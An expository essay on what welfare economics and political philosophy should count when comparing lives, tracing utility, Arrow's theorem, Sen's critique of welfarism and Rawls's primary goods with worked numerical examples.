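# What to count when comparing people's lives: utility, primary goods, resources and capabilities

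## How utility became the only thing social rankings counted, to 1970

A social ranking orders the possible outcomes for a group of people from better to worse. A government relies on one, if only implicitly, whenever it chooses between two budgets or tax systems. Two fields study what a defensible ranking would look like. Welfare economics evaluates policies, and social choice theory asks how the interests or preferences of many people can yield one collective judgement. Any ranking needs a measure of how well each person is doing. Until about 1970 nearly all economists used utility, a number that represents how happy a person is or how far they get what they want. Philosophers and economists have since proposed alternatives, including the all-purpose goods a person holds, the resources they control and the things they are able to do. The dispute is called "equality of what?", after a lecture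 the economist Amartya Sen published in 1980.

### What to measure and how to combine it

Three imaginary people live in the same city. Ada uses a wheelchair, and the city's buses have steps. Ben is content only with expensive wine. Cora grew up poor and has learned to want little.

| | Yearly income | Satisfaction (0 to 10) | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | £30,000 | 6 | Works and keeps warm, but cannot get about the city |
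| Ben | £30,000 | 4 | Works, keeps warm and goes where he likes |
| Cora | £12,000 | 8 | Works and gets about the city, but cannot heat her home |

Cora is worst off by income and Ben by satisfaction. Ben does best in the last column, but nobody can rank Ada and Cora there without first weighing mobility against warmth. Choosing a column means choosing a *currency of advantage*, the thing an evaluator measures when comparing two people's situations. A broader term, *informational basis*, covers all the kinds of fact that a rule for ranking outcomes may use.

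The evaluator also has to combine the measurements. Suppose the city has £1,000 to give to one of the three. The money would raise Ada's satisfaction by 0.1, since most of it would go on taxis. It would raise Ben's by 0.2, and Cora's by 0.3, because small comforts please her greatly. An evaluator who adds up satisfaction gives the money to Cora, while one who puts the worst-off person first gives it to Ben.

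John Broome, in *Modern utilitarianism*, writes the simple sum as G = g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + …, where each g is one person's wellbeing and G is the goodness of the outcome. Intermediate rules have the form G = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + f(g₃) + …, where f rises ever more slowly, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. If f is a square root, Cora still gets the money, by a small margin, but if f is a logarithm, Ben gets it. Ada doesn't get it under any of these rules, and an evaluator who thinks she should will probably do better to change what is counted than to keep adjusting f.

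The two choices are separate, and Broome treats them separately in his account of utilitarianism. He lists hedonism (a person's wellbeing is the excess of pleasure over pain in their life) and additivity (the goodness of an outcome for people is their total wellbeing) among the principles of the traditional doctrine, and anyone can accept one and reject the other.

The combining rule does, however, determine what kind of measurement the currency must provide. John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the example of deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare ticket to a Mozart concert. The giver compares *differences*, meaning how much each friend would gain. A sum of utilities needs only comparisons of that kind. Helping the worst-off first requires comparing *levels*, such as Ben's 4 and Cora's 8, and requires no information about how much each would gain.

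### Three meanings of utility

The oldest meaning of utility is pleasure. In *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham defined utility as an object's tendency to produce benefit, pleasure or happiness, which he treated as the same thing. Economists took up the word in the 1870s, when W. S. Jevons adopted Bentham's definition, and it soon came to mean the good a person receives rather than the object's power to produce it.

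In a second sense, utility is the satisfaction of desire. A desire can be satisfied without affecting how the person feels. If Ben wants his daughter abroad to be safe, and she is, his desire is satisfied even if he never hears news of her and feels nothing.

In the third sense, utility is only a number that represents choice. If Ben would take wine over beer, wine gets the larger number. When only the order matters, economists call the utility *ordinal*, and the numbers 2 and 1 work as well as 900 and 3. It makes no sense to add such numbers across people, because multiplying all of Ben's by a hundred would make them dominate the total without changing what he would choose.

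*Cardinal* utility also gives meaning to the size of the steps between numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how to get it from choices under risk, and Harsanyi spells out the link. Say that Ben could move from A to A′, or from B to B′. The first step is the larger for him exactly when he prefers an even chance of A′ or B to an even chance of B′ or A, because

½U(A′) + ½U(B) > ½U(B′) + ½U(A)

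rearranges to U(A′) − U(A) > U(B′) − U(B). This fixes the relative size of Ben's own steps. It leaves open how they compare with Cora's.

### From Bentham to Arrow and Harsanyi

Bentham made both choices together. He counted pleasure, and he added it up across people because he saw the community as a "fictitious body" whose interest is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou built welfare economics on this basis in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Kotaro Suzumura's *Pigou's "Old" Welfare Economics, Hicks's Farewell to Welfarism, and Sen's Non-Consequentialist Economics* (2016) states the standard reading of Pigou's programme as a formula, which is to choose the feasible outcome x that maximises u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x). Later economists attacked this formula, although Suzumura doubts that it captures Pigou's approach, because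 Pigou was looking for practical ways to improve people's lives and had no blueprint for an ideal economy.

They attacked it through an argument for redistribution. According to that argument, people value a further pound less as their income rises, so a pound means less to the rich than to the poor, and moving money from rich to poor raises total utility, provided production does not suffer. Lionel Robbins (1932), in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, accepted the premise for one person but denied that it justified comparisons between people. If two observers disagree about whether A prefers n to m, they can ask A or watch A choose. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, no test can settle the matter. Robbins remarked that a blood test would measure only blood. He did not object to people making such comparisons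 every day, but he held that they were value judgements, with no place in a science.

Broome faults the same argument for a different reason, because it tacitly assumes that wealth and wellbeing are related in the same way for everyone, which is plainly false. A utilitarian who drops the assumption should direct money to whoever benefits most from it. Harsanyi thought that economists influenced by logical positivism had greatly exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's satisfactions. We misjudge them, especially across cultures, but a mistaken judgement can still be meaningful. That seems right for hunger and pain, though Harsanyi conceded that it might not hold for the enjoyment of very esoteric art.

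At the time, though, Robbins won the argument. Paul Samuelson, whom Suzumura quotes, recalled that a generation of economists suddenly felt "naked in a cold world". Sen (1999) observes in *The Possibility of Social Choice* that they could have objected that Bentham's sum ignores distribution, or that it counts only utility. Instead they kept utility and stopped comparing it between people, which further narrowed an already narrow informational basis.

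Economists still had the principle, named after Vilfredo Pareto, that a change is an improvement if everyone gains. Most policies hurt somebody, so the principle seldom applies. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks tried to extend it by counting a change as an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers, whether or not they did. Tibor Scitovsky soon found that the test could rank A above B and also B above A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* adds the ethical objection that if the winners do compensate the losers, everyone gains and the Pareto principle is enough, and if they do not, the losers are still worse off.

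Abram Bergson (1938) and Samuelson (1947) wanted a complete ranking again. They wrote social welfare as a function W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)), where x is the outcome and Uᵢ(x) is the utility of person i in it. Samuelson's general statement was broader, allowing a function of any economic magnitudes that expressed any consistent ethical belief. But the version economists used depended only on individual utilities.

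Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), then asked where such a ranking could come from, if the only raw material is each person's own ordering of the outcomes. Majority voting will not do. Let the city choose between ramps on the buses, heating grants and a tax cut:

- Ada prefers ramps to heating and heating to the tax cut.
- Ben prefers the tax cut to ramps and ramps to heating.
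- Cora prefers heating to the tax cut and the tax cut to ramps.

Ramps beat heating by two votes to one, heating beats the tax cut, and the tax cut beats ramps, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

Arrow proved that the problem is general. He set five conditions for a rule that turns individual preferences into a social ranking. The rule must produce a consistent ranking for a wide range of preferences. An outcome must never fall in the social ranking because someone has come to like it better. The choice among given outcomes must depend only on how people order those outcomes. No social preference may hold regardless of what everyone wants, and there must be no dictator. With at least two people and at least three outcomes, no rule meets all five conditions. Arrow derived unanimity from these conditions, meaning that if everyone prefers x to y, society must too. In his later version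 of the theorem, he assumed unanimity instead of deriving it.

Arrow's rule uses less information than the table of Ada, Ben and Cora contains. It leaves out their incomes, their satisfaction scores and what each of them can do. For any pair of options, it uses only a list of who prefers which. The rule cannot favour the worst-off person, because nothing in the list identifies that person.

Harsanyi defended Bentham's sum using the modern, choice-based kind of utility. In 1953 he imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone in the society. If she follows expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, she will rank societies by average utility. In 1955 he proved that if a planner follows that theory and respects individuals' preferences about risky prospects, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The mathematics is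 sound, but whether it supports utilitarianism is open to dispute, because numbers that represent choices under risk may not measure how much good a person gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a very risk-averse observer could come arbitrarily close to considering only the worst-off.

Sen's 1970 work brought comparisons between people back into social choice theory. The formal literature that grew from it mostly compared utilities, even as Sen was starting to object to judging by utility alone.

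### Why unanimity leaves room for nothing else

*Welfarism* is the view that the goodness of an outcome depends only on the utilities people have in it. Bentham's sum of utilities is welfarist, and so is a rule that gives priority to the person with the lowest utility. The *Pareto principle*, which seems to assume much less, has two forms. Under *weak Pareto*, one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. Under *Pareto indifference*, two outcomes are equally good if everyone is indifferent between them.

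Many people who would reject welfarism accept Pareto indifference without a second thought. For a transitive ranking, however, the two are equivalent, a point that the economist John Weymark has stressed. (A ranking is transitive if, whenever x is at least as good as y and y at least as good as z, x is at least as good as z.)

In outcome x the buses have steps, and in outcome x′ they have ramps. Ada long ago arranged her life around staying at home, so she does not care which they have, and nor does anybody else. The three people's utilities are 6, 4 and 8 in both outcomes. A planner who values mobility would like to rank x′ higher, but Pareto indifference requires a tie because everyone's utility is the same. The planner accepts the tie but still wants mobility to count when people's interests conflict. In a third outcome, y, the utilities are 5, 5 and 7, so Ben prefers y and the others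 do not. Because of the ramps, the planner ranks x′ above y but y above x. By transitivity x′ is then above x, which contradicts the tie.

The general proof works the same way. Suppose each person has the same utility in x as in x′, and the same utility in y as in y′.

1. Everyone is indifferent between x and x′, so by Pareto indifference they are equally good. The same goes for y and y′.
2. Suppose x is at least as good as y. Then x′ is as good as x, x is at least as good as y, and y is as good as y′.
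3. By transitivity, x′ is at least as good as y′.

So any two pairs of outcomes with the same utilities must be ranked the same way, whatever else differs between them, which is what welfarism requires. Conversely, if everyone is indifferent between x and x′, each person's utility is the same in both, so a welfarist must rank x and x′ as equal, just as x is equal to itself.

This argument doesn't require the claim that happiness is all that matters. Pareto indifference applies directly only to outcomes that are tied for everyone, so accepting it is a small concession. Transitivity then extends that concession to every case where people disagree.

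Weak Pareto alone does not exclude non-utility facts. A planner could rank outcomes by total utility and use Ada's mobility only to break ties. That ranking is transitive and always follows a unanimous strict preference, yet it is not welfarist. Under it, the smallest difference in total utility overrides any amount of mobility. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell later showed that weak Pareto does exclude non-utility facts when combined with a continuity condition, which rules out such rankings.

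The proof has two limits. First, it needs "utility" and "indifferent" to be defined in the same terms. If utility means pleasure and indifference is a matter of preference, two outcomes can give everyone equal pleasure while people still prefer one of them, and step 1 fails. Second, the proof takes the people and their utilities as given. A planner can therefore respect Pareto indifference while counting Ada's utility double because she uses a wheelchair, so long as the doubling applies in every outcome. To exclude facts about persons as well, theorists add a second condition that the ranking of two outcomes may depend only on the utility levels people have in those two. Even without that condition, the extra weight gives the planner no reason to build the ramps, because Ada's utility is 6 with or without them, and doubling it makes 12 in both cases.

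## Sen's case against judging by utility alone, 1970 to 1981

Under the weak Pareto principle, a planner can still use facts other than utility to break ties. In 1970 Sen argued that even this principle conflicts with most people's belief that some matters are a person's own business. Over the following decade he extended the objection to welfarism itself. Economists who defended welfarism often widened the meaning of "utility", and some of Sen's arguments hold up better than others under the wider meaning.

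### The liberal paradox

People often object to majority voting because it could let a majority decide whether one person's walls are pink or white. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, showed that a similar objection applies to the Pareto principle. His example involves two people, whom later writers call the Prude and the Lewd, and one copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

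| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Prude | Nobody reads it | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it |
| The Lewd | The Prude reads it | The Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The Prude would rather read the book himself than let it corrupt the Lewd. The Lewd would most like the Prude to have to read it, and thinks it would be a waste if nobody did.

1. If the choice is between the Prude reading it and nobody reading it, that is the Prude's business. He prefers nobody, so nobody reading it is better than the Prude reading it.
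2. If the choice is between the Lewd reading it and nobody reading it, that is the Lewd's business. So the Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it.
3. Both of them prefer the Prude reading it to the Lewd reading it. By weak Pareto, that is better too.

The three judgements form a cycle, so whichever outcome the planner picks, another is better. Sen proved that any rule will produce a cycle for some preferences if it applies to every possible set of preferences, respects weak Pareto, and gives at least two people the final say over one pair of outcomes each.

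To apply steps 1 and 2, the planner has to know whose reading is at stake, and utility numbers don't include that information. Someone may want to keep a neighbour from reading a book more strongly than he wants to avoid reading it himself. Sen and Williams (1982) point out in *Utilitarianism and beyond* that the stronger desire need not be morally more important.

One objection is that Sen misdescribed rights. Isaac Levi (1982), in *Liberty and welfare*, credits Peter Bernholz with the observation that rights let people settle *features* of an outcome, such as who reads what, but do not give anyone control over how society ranks whole outcomes. On this view, the Prude leaves the book alone, the Lewd reads it, and there is no cycle in the social ranking. But both would have preferred the Prude to read it instead, so liberty still conflicts with unanimous preference.

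Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *In Defense of Welfarism*, would make the rights conditional. They replace the novel with a violent film and argue that people have a right to decide such things because the choice usually affects them far more than it affects others. Where it doesn't, the right need not apply, and the paradox disappears. But this seems to weaken the right seriously, because a reader would lose it once the neighbours minded enough, which is when the reader most needs it.

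### Principles as limits on information

Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, extended the point about missing facts to every principle for judging social outcomes. He argued that each principle makes some types of information inadmissible, meaning that its judgement must stay the same however those facts vary. Under Bentham's sum, if Ben's satisfaction were 10 points higher in every outcome, every total would rise by 10 and the ranking would not change, so Ben's starting level of satisfaction is inadmissible. Sen described Rawls's theory of justice in the same way, along with "historical" theories such as Robert Nozick's, in which the justice of a holding depends on how its owner acquired it.

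This suggests that we can test any principle by finding two cases that differ only in facts the principle excludes from consideration, and asking whether they deserve the same judgement.

Before applying the test to utilitarianism, Sen divided the doctrine into three components. In *Utilitarianism and Welfarism*, Sen (1979) aimed to criticise it without disputing that consequences are what count. According to the first component, *consequentialism*, people should choose actions, rules and institutions by the goodness of the states of affairs that result. Welfarism measures that goodness by people's utilities alone, and *sum-ranking* adds those utilities up, as Bentham did.

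Each component of utilitarianism discards information. Welfarism reduces everything about n people to n utility numbers. Sum-ranking adds these into one total, which loses the differences between people. Consequentialism then judges actions by that total, so that, as Sen and Williams put it, there is "no need to know who is doing what to whom".

Many critics of utilitarianism object only to adding utilities together. The natural alternative is a rule called *leximin*, which ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person and settles ties by the second worst-off, and so on upwards. In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) found this rule no better informed than adding. For two people, it ranks utilities of (3, 2) above both (4, 1) and (10, 1), so it ignores how much the better-off person loses. It also ignores how many people lose. Sen considered a milder version that applies only when the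 choice affects exactly two people, but reported a proof that, under standard conditions, anyone who accepts it must accept the full rule. A mixture of summing and leximin might avoid both faults, but it would still use only utilities. This left open whether any function of utilities could be enough.

### The tax and the torturer

Sen's example appeared in another paper of 1979, *Personal Utilities and Public Judgements*. Blackorby and colleagues restate it with these utilities:

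| | x: no change | y: transfer of food | z: torture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor person | 40 | 70 | 70 |
| Rich person | 100 | 80 | 80 |

In x the poor person is hungry and the rich one has plenty. In y the government takes food from the rich person as a tax and gives it to the poor one. In z there is no tax and the poor person is as hungry as in x, but he is a sadist, and the government lets him torture the rich person.

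The tax raises total utility from 140 to 150 and the lowest utility from 40 to 70, so anyone who adds up utilities or puts the worst-off first will approve of it. But utilities are the same under the torture (z) as under the tax (y), so a welfarist who approves of the tax must also approve of the torture, whatever rule they use to combine utilities. The example does not count against consequentialism, because a consequentialist can treat the torture itself as a bad feature of outcome z.

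In *Welfarism* (1981), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng replied that people uphold the ban on torture because torture damages attitudes and social harmony, and so lowers welfare in the long run, not because the ban is a basic value. Blackorby and colleagues add that the example depends on two implausible claims, that torturing someone can make up for going hungry and that losing some food is as bad as being tortured. Real victims suffer terribly, often for years, and a law permitting torture would spread cruelty well beyond two people. On their account, people intuitively judge z worse than y because of these effects, which the example excludes by assumption.

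That is a good reason to distrust the strength of the intuition, but it doesn't rescue welfarism, because welfarists offer their view as an ultimate principle. In *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, Ng (1990) held that such principles must apply in all conceivable circumstances, so nobody may dismiss a counterexample for being hypothetical. He was arguing against rights, but the same standard applies to his own view. Anyone who accepts the stipulated numbers and still thinks z worse than y has a reason to reject welfarism.

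### Pleasure in other people's deprivation

A less fanciful case came from the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) Sen quotes at length. If people enjoy discriminating against one another, a utilitarian must count that enjoyment like any other. Rawls held that such pleasure is "wrong in itself", because it requires violating a principle of equal liberty that those who feel it would have agreed to under fair conditions.

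Sen accepted the objection but thought Rawls had assumed more than he needed. An evaluator abandons welfarism by disregarding these pleasures, or even by counting them as good but less good than others. Suppose Ben's satisfaction would rise from 4 to 5 whether he got a better bottle of wine or enjoyed watching the bus leave without Ada. Ada's satisfaction is 6 and Cora's is 8 in both outcomes, so the total is 19 either way. An evaluator who counts the spiteful point at half its value gets 19 for the wine and 18.5 for the bus, and so ranks the wine higher even though the utilities are identical. To remain a welfarist, she would have to hold that a pleasure's intensity matters but its source never does, which very few people believe.

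In his chapter of Sen and Williams's collection, Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility altogether. He reasoned that utilitarians help others out of goodwill, and that no amount of goodwill towards one person can oblige anyone to help him hurt another. In the torture example, excluding the sadist's gain returns his utility in z to 40, the same as in x. The rich person's utility in z is 80, and z becomes the worst of the three outcomes.

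The verdict is right, but to reach it the evaluator must find out why the poor person is pleased, which is the sort of information a welfarist was supposed to do without. Harsanyi can still call his view welfarist if "utility" means the satisfaction left after the exclusion, but then the utility numbers already depend on a moral judgement. The exclusion also doesn't follow from his principle that a person's own preferences decide what is good for them. He allowed for mistakes by using a person's "true" preferences, those they would have with full information and careful reasoning, but he conceded that antisocial preferences might be true ones. He also admitted that nobody had yet produced a satisfactory theory of which interests are legitimate.

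Harsanyi's exclusion doesn't resolve the liberal paradox either. In the film version, one person fears that the film would harm his friend's character, and she thinks it would help him face the realities of life. Both are meddling without malice. Ng can answer this because he counts happiness and ignores preferences that spring from concern for other people. If a planner already counts everyone's happiness, also counting my concern for yours would count yours twice. Ignoring such preferences removes the unanimous preference in step 3, as long as concern for each other is the two people's only motive. If the thought of the other watching the film makes one of them miserable, Ng has to count the misery, and the conflict can return.

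### Urgency and rights

In *Preference and Urgency* (1975), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon asked what makes one person's claim on others stronger than another's. A man might want to build a monument to his god so much that he would willingly go without a decent diet, yet other people have more reason to help him eat than to help him build. Scanlon concluded that moral judgements rely on objective criteria of wellbeing, which don't depend on a person's tastes.

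Sen thought Scanlon's categories "too pure", because an evaluator can consider both how happy someone is and whether they are hungry, cold or oppressed. Welfarism is extreme because it gives no weight to such objective facts, and one can reject it while still giving weight to happiness.

Sen added that some urgent claims are not about wellbeing, however broadly defined. A woman who demands the same pay as the men in her job can argue that she does the same work, without claiming that she is worse off than they are. Sen found it hard to believe that such claims are really indirect claims about welfare.

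Ng believes that rights are, or ought to be, based on welfare. He argues that if someone keeps asking why free speech matters, the answers eventually appeal to welfare. Welfare also offers a way to settle conflicts between rights, as when a Melbourne radio station sacked a broadcaster for racist comments. And rights can lead to disaster. Ng imagines the Devil offering each person ten more years of life in return for becoming sterile. If everyone accepts, humanity dies out within about a century. Ng concludes that anyone who would forbid these contracts cannot hold freedom of contract as a basic principle.

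This counts against absolute rights, but not against the view that a right has *some* weight of its own, which a large enough loss of welfare can outweigh. Sen needs only this weaker view for his case against welfarism. Ng says he finds such mixed views unsustainable, but he defers the argument to a separate paper.

Ng's positive argument for welfarism starts from a world in which no being can feel happy or miserable. He says nothing would matter morally there, and infers that in our world only happiness and unhappiness ultimately matter. Sen and Williams reply that this doesn't follow, because utility might be an *admission condition*, so that nothing has value unless someone desires or enjoys it, without being the *measure* of how much value a thing has. They note that if utility were only an admission condition, something could be highly valuable while it gave someone the faintest pleasure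 and worthless once the pleasure stopped, which is awkward. Even so, Ng's example supports at most an admission condition.

### How much "utility" can cover

The most careful defence is the formal one by Blackorby and colleagues, who begin with assumptions that seem to let facts other than utility count. A planner's rule must work for every possible combination of utilities and other facts. Its ranking of two outcomes may depend on anything true in those two, including whether Ada uses a wheelchair. The rule must also satisfy Pareto indifference.

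Suppose Ada uses a wheelchair in outcomes x and y. Outcome z has the same utilities as x, and w the same as y, but in z and w she can walk. The rule must cover a case in which all four are possible. Given Pareto indifference and transitivity, the planner must, as before, rank x against y the same way as z against w, so the wheelchair makes no difference to the ranking. Pareto indifference alone left the planner free to count Ada's utility double because of her disability, but this argument rules that out.

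The proof is valid, so anyone who wants facts other than utility to count has to reject one of its assumptions. Sen rejects Pareto indifference. Blackorby and colleagues defend Pareto indifference with the principle of *minimal individual goodness*, that one outcome can be better than another only if at least one person is better off in it. Otherwise, they warn, society may make "empty gestures" that help nobody. They also raise the utilities in the torture example. If the utilities in z were 71 and 81, both people would be better off with the torture than with the tax, so anyone who still preferred the tax would be rejecting weak Pareto too.

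They concede that their axioms would lose much of their appeal without an account of wellbeing that covers every aspect of a good life. One account they favour is by the philosopher James Griffin, whose list includes enjoyment, health, liberty, accomplishment and good relationships. They would even let a welfarist use Sen's later account, based on what people do and are able to do, provided it ranked all the possible lives for each person. The economist James Mirrlees, in his chapter of Sen and Williams's collection, likewise refused to equate utility with a person's own idea of their wellbeing, because people make mistakes about what is good for them.

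If utility is defined this widely, welfarists can accept much of what Sen says. Hunger, cold and oppression make a life go worse, so they lower utility even for someone who doesn't mind them. Sen's complaint that utility leaves out such facts depends on the narrow meaning, in which utility is pleasure or the satisfaction of desire, as does his worry about people who have learned to be content with little. Emmanuelle Benicourt (2008), in *Amartya Sen's misleading conception of utilitarianism*, objects that he got even the narrow meaning wrong, because Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick all took happiness as their standard, not the fulfilment of desire. She may be right about the history, but the sadist example works just as well if his 70 measures happiness.

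The equal-pay claim doesn't depend on a narrow account of how well a life goes. Everyone's life could go equally well in two outcomes, by the most comprehensive account available, even if only the first has equal pay. In the first, the woman earns what the men earn. In the second, her employer pays her less because she is a woman, but a lucky inheritance exactly makes up for the money and the insult. Nobody is better off in the first outcome, so by minimal individual goodness it cannot be better. Sen would say that it is, because in the second her employer still treats her unfairly. This case doesn't rely on sadists or strange facts about torture, and it is probably harder for a welfarist to explain away.

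## Rawls's primary goods and the problem of weighting them, from 1971

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls compared people by their shares of *primary goods*, which are all-purpose means such as rights, opportunities and income, and not by their happiness. Claims to these goods, like the demand for equal pay, do not depend on how satisfied anyone is.

Many economists at first overlooked the change. In *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, Gilardone (2011) describes how Sen himself treated Rawls's rule as one about the *utility* of the worst-off person for most of the 1970s. Sen corrected this in a footnote in 1979, and Rawls later called the utility reading a serious misunderstanding of his philosophy.

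### The goods and the principles

Rawls grouped the goods under five headings in 1982, in his chapter of Sen and Williams's collection:

1. basic liberties, such as freedom of thought, conscience and association, and the political liberties
2. freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, with a range of opportunities to choose from
3. the powers that come with offices and positions of responsibility
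4. income and wealth
5. the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that people normally need if they are to have a sense of their own worth

Rawls proposed two principles of justice for how a society's main institutions should distribute these goods. The first, the principle of equal liberty, gives everyone the same right to the most extensive set of basic liberties that all can have together. The second allows social and economic inequalities on two conditions. They must attach to positions open to everyone under *fair equality of opportunity*, so that people with similar talents and motivation have similar chances whatever family they come from. They must also bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged, which Rawls called the *difference principle*. He argued that people would agree to these principles if they had to choose without knowing their own talents,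 social class or aims in life.

The difference principle starts from equal shares. Suppose that strictly equal pay would give everyone £20,000, while an economy that rewards scarce skills would give the lowest-paid group £24,000 and the highest-paid £60,000. The inequality is just unless another arrangement would give the lowest-paid group even more. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains why Rawls did not start from people's present holdings. Past injustice has left some people with more bargaining power than others, and any gains measured from their present holdings would reflect that injustice.

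Rawls puts his principles in a strict order, with equal liberty first, then fair opportunity, then the difference principle. So a government may not restrict freedom of conscience to raise the wages of the poor. Rawls thought this order also helped his theory avoid Sen's liberal paradox, because people cannot sign away their basic liberties, and other people's wishes about those liberties do not count.

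Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, pointed out that Rawls's case for putting liberty first depends on the factual assumption that people above a certain level of wealth would not give up any liberty for more money. If everyone felt that way, Arrow added, a utilitarian who summed their satisfactions would put liberty first too (although a sum could still favour taking some liberty from one person to give others more). Harsanyi objected that people normally accept limited trade-offs between goods, as Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark report in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*. His objection matters for measurement as well as policy, because a good with absolute priority needs no weight, but someone has to set a rate of exchange if people may trade liberty against income.

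### Why Rawls counted means

In 1971 Rawls described primary goods as things a rational person wants whatever else they want. Someone who hopes to build a temple and someone who hopes to race cars will both do better with more freedom and more money. By 1982 he had made clear that he derived the list from a view of citizens, not from a survey of what people want. In this view, citizens have the power to act on a sense of justice and the power to form, revise and pursue their own idea of a good life. They need freedom of thought to use either power, and they need income to pursue almost any aim. The list therefore still holds if some people turn out to care little for money, but it depends on a view of citizenship that some people may not share.

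Rawls did not go on to measure how much satisfaction people get from these means, partly because he thought their aims had no common scale. He imagined a society in which one group values contemplation, gentleness and the care of nature, while the other enjoys risk and competition. Each finds the other's way of life distasteful. To say which group is doing better, an evaluator would need a ranking of whole lives, aims included. Rawls followed Arrow in writing such a ranking as

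w = u(x, y)

where x is a person's circumstances, y is everything about the person that affects how well off they are, including abilities and aims, and w is their overall wellbeing. Rawls's own index has the form

g = f(x, p)

where x now lists only the person's primary goods, and p stands for the features that all citizens share as citizens. Because p is the same for everyone, two people with the same primary goods always get the same score.

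Rawls argued that if a society adopted u as its public standard for ranking lives, its members would have to treat their own aims as adjustable. A believer who could get a higher score by losing her faith would have a reason to lose it. He called such people "bare persons", and thought the idea made psychological sense only if pleasure is the one good. Arrow shared some of this unease, writing that reducing an individual to a list of qualities seemed to deny their individuality. This is a strong objection to an official ranking of entire lives, but a much weaker objection to comparing satisfaction at all, since a nurse can tell that one patient is in more pain than another without ranking their entire lives.

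Rawls proposed primary goods as a standard for judging a society's main institutions, one that citizens with opposed aims could all check. Anyone can find out whether the law protects freedom of worship, and incomes, though not easy to measure, are open to public inspection. He did not want primary goods to replace every other comparison. Friends can still choose birthday presents by what will please, and doctors can still look at medical need.

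Rawls also held that people are responsible for their aims. Arrow had illustrated what the index leaves out with two people on the same income, whom Rawls has to call equally well off. One is content with water and soy flour, and the other is desperate without plovers' eggs and claret made before the nineteenth-century vine blight.

Rawls accepted and defended this. He replied in 1982 that people play some part in forming their tastes and know roughly what share of goods to expect. Those with cheap tastes have presumably fitted their wants to their means, and he thought it unfair to give them less in order to spare others the results of poor foresight or self-discipline. He proposed a division of responsibility in which society secures liberties, opportunities and fair shares of the other goods, and individuals adjust their aims to what they can expect. Wanting something intensely gives a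 person no claim to it, just as a strong religious conviction gives nobody a claim to suppress other faiths.

On this measure Ben has no complaint, since he has the same income and rights as Ada. Cora has the strongest claim of the three. Her contentment does not weaken it, because she has trimmed her wants to fit a low income, and Rawls asked people to adjust to a *fair* share. His reply works less well for tastes that people neither chose nor can change. He conceded that holding people responsible for their aims makes sense only if they can revise them, and philosophers have argued since the 1980s about who should pay when people cannot.

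### From several goods to one index

Arrow's other objection was that combining primary goods into an *index* is as difficult in principle as comparing people's utilities, the difficulty that primary goods seemed to avoid. An index is a rule that turns bundles of several goods into a single ranking. If one arrangement gives people at least as much of every good as another does, and more of some, it is plainly better for them, and no index is needed. Wolff (2022), in *The Indexing Problem*, describes the harder case that does require one, in which an arrangement offers more income but less power than another.

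Suppose a country can organise its economy around either conventional firms or worker-run firms. The table shows what the worst-off group would get, with authority at work scored from 0 to 10. The index in the last two columns is income plus a cash value for each point of authority.

| | Income | Authority | Index at £1,000 a point | Index at £2,000 a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional firms | £24,000 | 2 | £26,000 | £28,000 |
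| Worker-run firms | £20,000 | 5 | £25,000 | £30,000 |

If a point of authority is valued at £1,000, the difference principle favours conventional firms, and at £2,000 it favours worker-run ones. The ranking changes at about £1,333, where three extra points of authority make up for £4,000 of lost income. If the same bundles belonged to two occupations within one economy, the weights would determine which occupation was worst off, and so whose prospects the institutions ought to raise.

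Rawls recognized the weighting problem in 1971 and thought he could reduce it. Under his principles, liberties are equal and opportunities fair, so nobody has to weigh them against other goods. Only income, wealth and authority vary. People with little authority usually have low incomes too, so an evaluator can normally identify the worst-off group without weights. The index is then needed only for that group, because the difference principle does not depend on how far ahead the others are. To find the weights, the evaluator takes the standpoint of a representative member of the group and asks which combination of goods it would be rational to prefer. Rawls admitted that this relied on intuition, but he thought intuitions about prudence safer than moral ones.

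These steps remove many comparisons, but not the one in the table, where both bundles belong to the worst-off group and liberty is not at stake. Rawls suggests using the preference of a representative member. That would settle the matter if members agreed, but one may want a say at work and another may want the £4,000. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, finds Rawls's suggestion vague and says it seems to involve a kind of averaging. Anyone with unusual preferences can complain that officials are judging her situation by someone else's priorities. The philosopher Richard Arneson later developed this complaint into a dilemma.

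In 1982 Rawls worked mostly with a simpler version of the difference principle that counts only income and wealth. He conceded that this version could not settle the choice between democratic socialism and a democracy based on private property, because that choice also depends on authority and self-respect. Arrow had already written that if Rawls could solve the weighting problem by reducing everything to one good, utilitarians could do the same and then add it up. He allowed that Rawls had one advantage over them, because the difference principle needs only comparisons of levels.

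Rawls also questioned whether an index has to be accurate in the way Arrow assumed. He wrote that setting the weights is "a moral and practical problem", and that the solution is a standard citizens can accept and use. The resulting shares need only fit citizens' sense of justice closely enough that they keep cooperating willingly, and legislators can fill in the details once they know their society's circumstances.

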